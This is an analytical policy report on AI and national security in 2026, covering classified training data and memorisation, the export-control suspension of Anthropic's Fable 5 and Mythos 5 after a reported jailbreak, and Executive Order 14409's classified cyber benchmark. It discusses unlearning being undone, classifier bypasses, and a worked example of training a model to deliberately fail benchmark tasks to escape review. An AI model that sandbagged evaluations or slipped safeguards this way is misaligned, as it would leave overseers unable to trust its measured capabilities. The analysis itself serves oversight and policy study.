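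This is reassuring about ordinary training on trillions of words, where one document leaves little trace on average, but much less so about a military version of a model. If the same rate held at 70 billion parameters, far beyond the sizes Morris and colleagues tested, the weights could store about 250 billion bits. A good program can compress a page of 3,000 characters to roughly 3,000 bits, so the weights could hold more than 80 million pages. The base model has already used much of that capacity, but further training can overwrite what it holds. A collection of classified reports might be far smaller than 80 million pages, and the developer might train the model on it several times.

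Intelligence reporting also repeats the same facts, so a fact from one agent can appear in the original cable, a daily summary, a briefing for ministers and a dozen later assessments. Removing exact duplicates before training is easy and reduces memorisation, but it won't remove repetitions that are worded differently.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

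Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The inequality must hold in both directions, so leaving a record out can't change the odds much either. In training, the result is the finished set of weights, so the same limit covers anything a user later does with them, including asking the model a million questions.

At ε = 1, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Suppose that without a certain report, training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that names a particular agent when asked. With the report in the data, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million.

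The limit weakens quickly if the data contain copies. Each copy multiplies it by e, so for ten copies the limit is e^10, or about 22,000. The chance that training produces a model that names the agent could then be as high as 22,000 in a million, or 2.2 per cent. The true chance may be much lower, since the formula gives only an upper limit, but the guarantee is weak, and an agent who appears in forty reports has almost none.

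To train a model this way, developers usually cap how far each record can move the weights and add random noise to every adjustment. Google used the method to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a very small probability that this limit fails. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the company says the model was about as useful as models trained without such protection roughly five years earlier. An intelligence agency that wants an AI system because it is advanced would find that a serious drawback.

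The agency could choose a larger unit of protection, such as every report that mentions a given agent. That would fix the problem of copies but require more noise, and it still would not protect secrets that are common knowledge inside the agency. Differential privacy allows a model to learn what many records have in common, and in medical research that is its purpose. If a thousand classified records give the range of the same missile, a differentially private model may learn that range.

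### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can also remove dangerous material before training. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text that could help with biological weapons out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted learning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

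That last limitation might be an advantage for a military model. An agency could remove the names of agents and the details of collection methods from the training data, train the model on the rest to learn military vocabulary and image analysis, and use retrieval to supply the sensitive facts to people allowed to see them.

The filter would need a way to identify sensitive text, though, and classification labels are a poor guide. In August 2026 the US Air Force asked industry for software to help classify documents. In its notice, the Air Force said that outdated programs contribute to high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In a memo of 5 October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a limited version of such software within 180 days. A filter that relied on the present labels would remove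 harmless text marked Secret and let through secrets that had not been marked.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove or suppress particular knowledge in a model that has already been trained. Tests have repeatedly found that the knowledge was only hidden. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained "unlearned" models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first group. The models regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. If the information had left the weights, relearning some facts should not have restored the others.

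Later studies also found that models can retain or recover knowledge they were trained to forget. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), found that models kept about 21 per cent of this knowledge on average, and 83 per cent after routine compression of the weights. Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that a few steps of further training, sometimes 16 or fewer, could undo the leading unlearning methods.

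Unlearning may still be worth using as one layer of protection when people can only query a model and have no access to its weights. It can't justify moving the weights to a less secure network, where someone might copy them and spend as long as they like trying to recover the removed material. The dependable way to remove a document from a model is to return to a version saved before the model was trained on that document and retrain without it.

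### The classification of trained weights

Under US government marking standards, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, whoever writes a document that draws on classified sources must mark it with the highest classification level of any information in it. If a report combines forty unclassified paragraphs with one Top Secret sentence, the whole report is Top Secret.

Classified information stays classified when it takes a new form. One agency's regulation, on the government's eCFR site, counts the "generation in new form" of classified information as derivative classification, along with paraphrase and restatement. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines information broadly enough to cover knowledge in any physical form. On a cautious reading, the weights of a model trained on even one Top Secret report are therefore Top Secret.

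The contractor Everforth ECS says in its marketing material that models "inherit the same classification" as their sensitive training data, but this has no legal authority. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) sets standards for handling classified information across the US government. In its notice of 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibits staff from entering classified information into AI systems that connect to the internet or to any environment not accredited for it. The notice gives no rule for classifying weights. It separates "open" systems, which may change as people use them, from "closed" ones, which stay fixed after deployment. This distinction helps an agency judge whether information that users enter could appear in later answers. But a model that was trained on secrets and then stayed fixed would count as closed, even though it already contained those secrets.

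An official could object that the marking rule covers information "included" in a document, and that weights don't include a report that left no recoverable trace in them. The argument is reasonable but hard to apply, because testers can't establish that a model has retained no secrets. If it produces a secret, they know it retained that one, but they can try only a sample of questions, and the findings on unlearning give little reason to assume a secret is gone because the model fails to produce it.

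The rule also restricts a model more than a report. Authors mark each paragraph of a classified report with its own level, so someone can cut out the Top Secret sentence and share the rest more widely. Nobody can mark or cut a model's weights that way, so a single Top Secret document in a training set of 10,000 would limit the whole model to people cleared for Top Secret.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 analysts, of whom 300 have access to compartment A, 200 to compartment B and 60 to both. If the agency trains a model on documents from both compartments, only those 60 people may use it freely. Adding a third compartment to the training data would make the model useful to more of the agency, but would probably reduce the number of people who may use it freely again.

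The agency might give more people access to the model and check each answer before they see it. Those checks could be slow if they followed existing practice for classified computers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* tells staff who are unsure about a piece of output to mark it at the highest level their system is approved for until a trained reviewer examines it. An analyst who asked a Top Secret model for a routine summary might have to keep the answer in a safe until it was reviewed. The Pentagon already has a backlog of about 140 million pages of paper records to review, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the Air Force notice. At one minute a page, that is more than 1,100 years of work for one person. Another AI model could check the answers faster, but it would have to recognise the secrets to block them, and it would miss some.

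### Separate models for separate compartments

The most direct solution is to train a separate model for each group of people. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes one "expert" model for every combination of job and clearance. An organisation with four jobs and five clearance levels, from unclassified to the equivalent of Top Secret, would need 20 models. The security is easy to understand because a model can't reveal a document it wasn't trained on, but each model has less training data. Experiments in *DOMBA* showed that training by access level could make models substantially less useful for this reason.

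Adapters reduce the training this approach requires. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on one collection of documents while the main model stays fixed. In *PermDoRA* (2026), each subject area has its own adapter, and the system loads or merges only those that a user's role permits. Ten compartments would need ten adapters instead of a model for each of the 1,023 possible combinations of access. Merged adapters can interfere with each other, which is the subject of the paper. A merged adapter also draws on several compartments at once, so an agency would have to protect it accordingly.

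*DOMBA* divides the documents into two groups by access level, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions so that the probability of each word stays close to the lower of the two models' estimates. Suppose a secret code name appears only in the first model's training data. The first model gives it a 60 per cent chance of being the next word, and the second gives it 0.1 per cent. The ordinary average of the two is about 30 per cent, but the harmonic mean, one of the averages that *DOMBA* allows, is 0.2 per cent. Common words, to which both models assign a high probability, are almost unaffected. The protection fails if the same secret is in both groups, so someone first has to find out which access levels share secrets. That would be difficult in an agency whose reports constantly quote each other.

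Other researchers keep everything in one set of weights and try to control what each user can get out of it. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the model's internal signals while it answers, according to the user's permissions. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) gives authorised users a key that rearranges the weights and unlocks guarded knowledge, while everyone else runs the same file in its public form. Either method might stop an ordinary employee from coming across another compartment's secrets. Both leave the secrets in the file, so it would keep its high classification, and a thief would have all of them, protected by at most a key.

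### Secrets assembled from harmless pieces

Even perfect control over secret documents can't protect every secret, because people can infer some of them by combining unclassified facts. Suppose one record shows that a base has ordered cold-weather boots for 800 people, another that the base has cancelled leave for the second half of January, and a third that a transport company has booked a ship to a Norwegian port. Each record is harmless alone, but together they suggest where a unit is going and when.

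Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that qualifies for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. Officials can check a folder of twenty papers for such connections, but a training set has too many combinations to check by hand. Even 1,000 documents contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

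Models can infer facts during training that their data never states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues trained a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed one. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no training example contained that fact. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on harder problems, and the models in the experiment are several generations old. The paper raises the concern that removing a fact from the training data may not stop a model from learning it if the evidence for it remains.

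A model may infer classified information by combining documents that are each correctly labeled "unclassified", so neither filtering by label nor training a separate model for each compartment would prevent it. Differential privacy wouldn't help much either if the evidence is spread over many records. A model that uses retrieval can also combine the passages a search returns, but the system can record which passages it used. An investigator could then see how the answer came about and restrict access to one of the sources. She would have little idea which training documents had led to an answer from a trained model.

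### Retiring the weights

An agency may eventually have to lock the weights away or destroy them. The same secrets could also be in checkpoints, backups, compressed versions and adapters, or in a smaller model that staff trained on the original's answers, a practice called distillation. Deletion works only if the agency has kept track of every copy and none has left its control.

Waiting for the secrets to be declassified would take a long time. The regulation in the eCFR requires a new document drawn from classified sources to carry the latest declassification date among them. If the same rule applied to weights, a model trained on thousands of reports would stay classified until the last of them was due for declassification, perhaps 25 years later, when it would be useful only to historians and foreign intelligence services.

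The Pentagon's removal of Claude was simpler because, as far as anyone has reported, the model's weights held none of the Pentagon's secrets. According to Vincent, Emil Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. If Claude had been trained on classified reports, officials would also have had to guard or destroy a file that combined those reports with Anthropic's trade secrets, during a lawsuit with the company.

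AI companies also replace their models often. Michael told reporters that the leading developer changes "every month" or "maybe every week". An agency that uses retrieval can connect its library to each new model, but one that trains models has to repeat the training each time and store or destroy the old weights. If five suppliers each released two models a year and the agency trained a separate version for each of ten compartments, it would create 100 sets of classified weights annually.

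## The June 2026 order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night, although the government owned neither the models nor the company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

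### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

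According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew about the release in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who claimed that the government had approved the release.

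On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

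Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable 5's users lost access by about 10 p.m. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic chose to cut off all users because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check their nationality. Lutnick had also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

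The two sides met almost daily for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

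### The terms of return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model had become worse and now censored basic biology questions.

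The company also made four commitments to the government:

- Officials will get early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
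- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's testers praised the old safeguards three weeks after the department had treated them as inadequate.

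Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed ten days before the first letter, set up a voluntary review of new models.

### How the order worked in law

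The Commerce Department used a power that it had built for goods and technical information:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
2. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to it, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule.
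3. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment period. BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.
4. A deemed export, meaning a release to a foreign person inside the United States, counts as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

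If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opened Fable 5 in San Francisco, the order treated this as an export to Canada.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second provision an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners, and notes that the letter named no military intelligence use that the models made possible.

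It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet "releases" it, since the customer sends a question and receives an answer while the weights stay on a server. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

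The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access gives away part of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* counters that engineers can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another theory, under which a single answer from a model might count as controlled "technology" if someone needs it to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Restricting only those answers would fit the government's stated worry better than banning all access. But Lutnick's letter named two models and did not limit the ban to particular kinds of answer.

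Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the models' weights best, because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them. The legally strongest part of the order therefore applied to some of the people who might have fixed the problem.

The public knows the wording of the order only because journalists obtained the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not describe the jailbreak or the evidence for it.

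In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review the order before it was issued, and that Kessler said the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do, however, normally review licence applications to BIS.

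Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in a federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, which ended most of what Legion had wanted the court to stop.

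### Why nationality is hard to check

A website can estimate where a user is, but location is a poor guide to nationality. Location checks misclassify Americans travelling abroad and foreigners in the United States, such as a German on a work visa in Chicago. Users can also disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through a computer elsewhere. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, adds that the order did not stop an American from using the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner.

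Checking passports would be slow and would still produce errors. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A check that was 99.9 per cent accurate would misclassify 100,000 of every 100 million people, and each foreigner it let through could put the company in breach.

Checking users' citizenship is even harder with business customers. If a company with 500 employees has connected Fable 5 to its internal software through a single account, Anthropic can see the account's requests but not which employee made each one or what citizenship they hold. The company would have to find every tool that uses the model and work out who has access to it. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a customer might have been using Fable 5 without choosing it.

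The rule was also badly suited to an AI laboratory. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. An American laboratory that had to exclude them from its best models would lose much of their work and find it hard to recruit abroad. The order also cut off allied governments. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, although it had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the release.

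The second letter replaced the nationality test with a list of trusted institutions. A listed organisation could give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees without a licence, which made the order much easier to follow. The hard part was now choosing the institutions. Semafor reports that US officials had worried about a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

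### The government's case

Officials feared that foreign hackers or intelligence services would get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach abilities that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's defence of acting quickly, in which the government stops the possible export first and settles the technical dispute afterwards. If the fear was justified, even a few days' delay could have let an attacker use the model.

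David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, Sacks also said he hoped Anthropic would solve the problem and Fable 5 would return to general release. This is roughly what happened, which counts against the suspicion that officials wanted the model withdrawn permanently.

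Ratcliffe (2026), the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons" in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. He did not mention Anthropic or the order. The comparison has limits, since no government would let the general public use a nuclear weapon, and the Commerce Department cleared Fable 5 for public use on 30 June, the day he gave the speech. It is an argument for treating the most capable models as a matter of national security, but it does not help to decide whether this jailbreak was dangerous.

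### The case against the order

Anthropic's main objection was that the evidence did not support the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested other models on the software weaknesses in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Every model it tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness. If these results are right, Chinese military intelligence could have used a Chinese model to produce everything in Amazon's report.

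Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

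This evidence is a good answer to the complaint about one jailbreak, but not to the wider worry about Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a bypass of all Fable 5's safeguards could give the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic said that no tester had found such a bypass but that someone probably would. The government could reasonably have asked for stronger safeguards for that reason alone, but it is harder to see why it needed to set a 90-minute deadline three days after a release it had known about in advance.

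Critics also objected to the process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set the procedure and officials to base decisions on technical facts. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should decide whether to require licences for frontier models, and under what standards. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the department increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

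The government's choice of company added to the distrust. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its label as a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. That explains why OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, but it does not address Anthropic's finding that GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had reported. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

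The R Street Institute expects the order to encourage other countries to build their own AI or buy it elsewhere, because the US government can cut off their access without warning. European officials expressed frustration at depending on US decisions. A US restriction can therefore protect a model for a few weeks while giving foreign governments a reason to fund competing models.

### What the government could and could not stop

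The order let the government quickly control the use of models it did not own. The public lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived. But the government depended on Anthropic to carry out the shutdown and train the new classifier. Its power came from the threat of penalties, which remained after the order ended. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

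Users still had what they had obtained in the three days between the release and the shutdown. A foreign customer who had asked Fable 5 to review a program on 10 June still had the answer on 13 June. Anthropic's policy was to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it could search past conversations for misuse, but it could not delete the answers from users' computers.

Anthropic's foreign employees knew far more about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than any customer did. Suppose a French researcher there had found a cheaper way to train the models. The 12 June order would have barred her from using Fable 5, but she could still have explained her method from memory to a colleague in Paris. Her contract and trade secret law might have forbidden that, but Lutnick's letter did not cover what the models' makers had learned. When the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June, they regained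 the use of Mythos 5, having kept their knowledge of how to build it throughout.

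## Executive Order 14409 and oversight of classified AI programmes

While the Commerce Department was restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, other officials were writing a standing procedure for reviewing new AI models, which President Trump had asked for in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The procedure relies on a classified test of how well a model can hack, and the administration has refused to publish the rest of the procedure. Congress, inspectors general, auditors, judges and the government's own staff can each check only part of this work.

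### What the order sets up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models.

The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model above the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have passed it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as giving the director the final decision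 on each model.

The voluntary framework works in stages:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", which receive the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

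The 30 days end at the planned release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October, the government could have it from 1 September, six weeks before the public. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China.

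By its own terms, Section 3 cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence for new models. Under Section 5, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out on the day of the signing that a developer can't refuse the label, even though it can refuse to hand over its model. The NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

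### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. The official said the government did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

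Unnamed sources disclosed some of the contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit who could use them and log each person's access. Exempting models with openly published weights is odd from a security standpoint, because nobody can recall them after release, which makes a review beforehand more valuable.

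Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the framework "baffling", Fortune (2026) reported. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it, according to Semafor. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the R Street Institute, which had opposed the export order in June.

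Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

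The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index describing each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- Twenty-eight records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, name trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.
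- The only record the government cited on its legal authority is a draft executive order on AI security from 24 May.

The government withheld the framework partly under FOIA's national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. The White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since. The rules allow them to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction.

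No news outlet appears to have reported a release of the framework by 4 December 2026, though the agencies involved published other work on AI. On 16 October the NSA and two civilian agencies issued ten practices for preventing and handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its limits, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. On 2 December the NSA joined a public statement about AI's effect on encryption, which did not name the ciphers affected (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). The NSA can evidently write publicly about dangerous capabilities without giving details that would help an attacker.

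### Why critics call it licensing

In his October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner listed some of the open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. He explains his phrase "de facto licensing" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he wrote for the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did.

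The June directive on Fable 5 showed companies what the government could do to a model it objected to. OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. In July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner concludes that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests.

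The White House denies this. In a post PBS quoted in June, it said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would harm free speech and innovation. Conner's argument also depends on treating the export controls as a punishment, whereas officials described them as a response to a particular security flaw. He accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. But the Commerce Department's later warning to companies that did not follow the voluntary route makes his reading more persuasive.

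The arrangement also lacks most of the protections that a licensing law normally gives applicants, such as set criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal against a refusal. GPT-5.6 spent two weeks in limited release, and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that outsiders could not tell when the government's time limit had started or what would happen when it expired.

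A formal licence requirement would probably fail in court. Just Security argues that the president would need existing statutory authority or a new law from Congress, and that judges would quickly block any scheme without either. An informal request is harder to challenge because the company has agreed to it and there may be no written decision for a judge to review.

### Should the benchmark be secret?

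A cyber benchmark lists what the government thinks a dangerous model can do. Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy and opposes much of the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If some tasks use unpatched flaws in real software, publishing them would also give attackers targets.

Developers could also manipulate scores on a public benchmark so that they no longer measure hacking ability. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a model is covered once it solves 50. A developer whose model solves 60 could train it to fail 11 of them. The model would then score 49 and avoid being covered, with nearly all its hacking ability intact. A developer that wanted to impress customers could instead raise its model's score by training it on the answers.

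Secrecy can also hide a bad test. Suppose the testers give a model one hour for each task, while a real attacker would let it run for a week. The model fails most tasks, stays below the threshold and goes on sale without a review. Security researchers would probably notice the mistake within days if the method were public, but when it is classified, only people with security clearance can notice it, including some who designed the test.

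The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Outsiders can't tell whether any of this has happened. The report also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

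Secrecy is unfair to companies too. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't show that the test was wrong without knowing what it measured. Large developers can hire people with security clearances and talk to officials regularly, but a start-up may not find out that its next model is covered until the model is nearly finished.

Public testing has shrunk over the same period. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

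### Ways to publish part of it

The government could publish its method and keep the test items secret. De Mooy compares this with export controls, which for decades have used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, alongside classified assessment methods. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, along with a rough screen such as the amount of computing used in training. A developer could then predict whether its model would need a review, though the final decision would rest on the classified tests. The screen would miss some models, because more efficient methods and further training can make a model more capable without pushing it over a computing limit.

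A panel of academic and industry experts with security clearances could examine the items themselves, check whether the tasks were realistic and the scoring consistent, and publish a short unclassified opinion. This would catch an error like the one-hour limit. But the government would decide who got a clearance, and a reviewer who disagreed with the NSA could not give the public the technical reasons. The lawyers in the *Progressive* case were similarly unable to share classified details with their own clients.

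The NSA could also publish test items after a delay. The obvious time to publish a task based on a software flaw is when a fix is generally released. The agency could retire some tasks each year and publish them with the scores. Researchers would then learn whether the previous year's test was any good, but too late to correct the decisions that relied on it.

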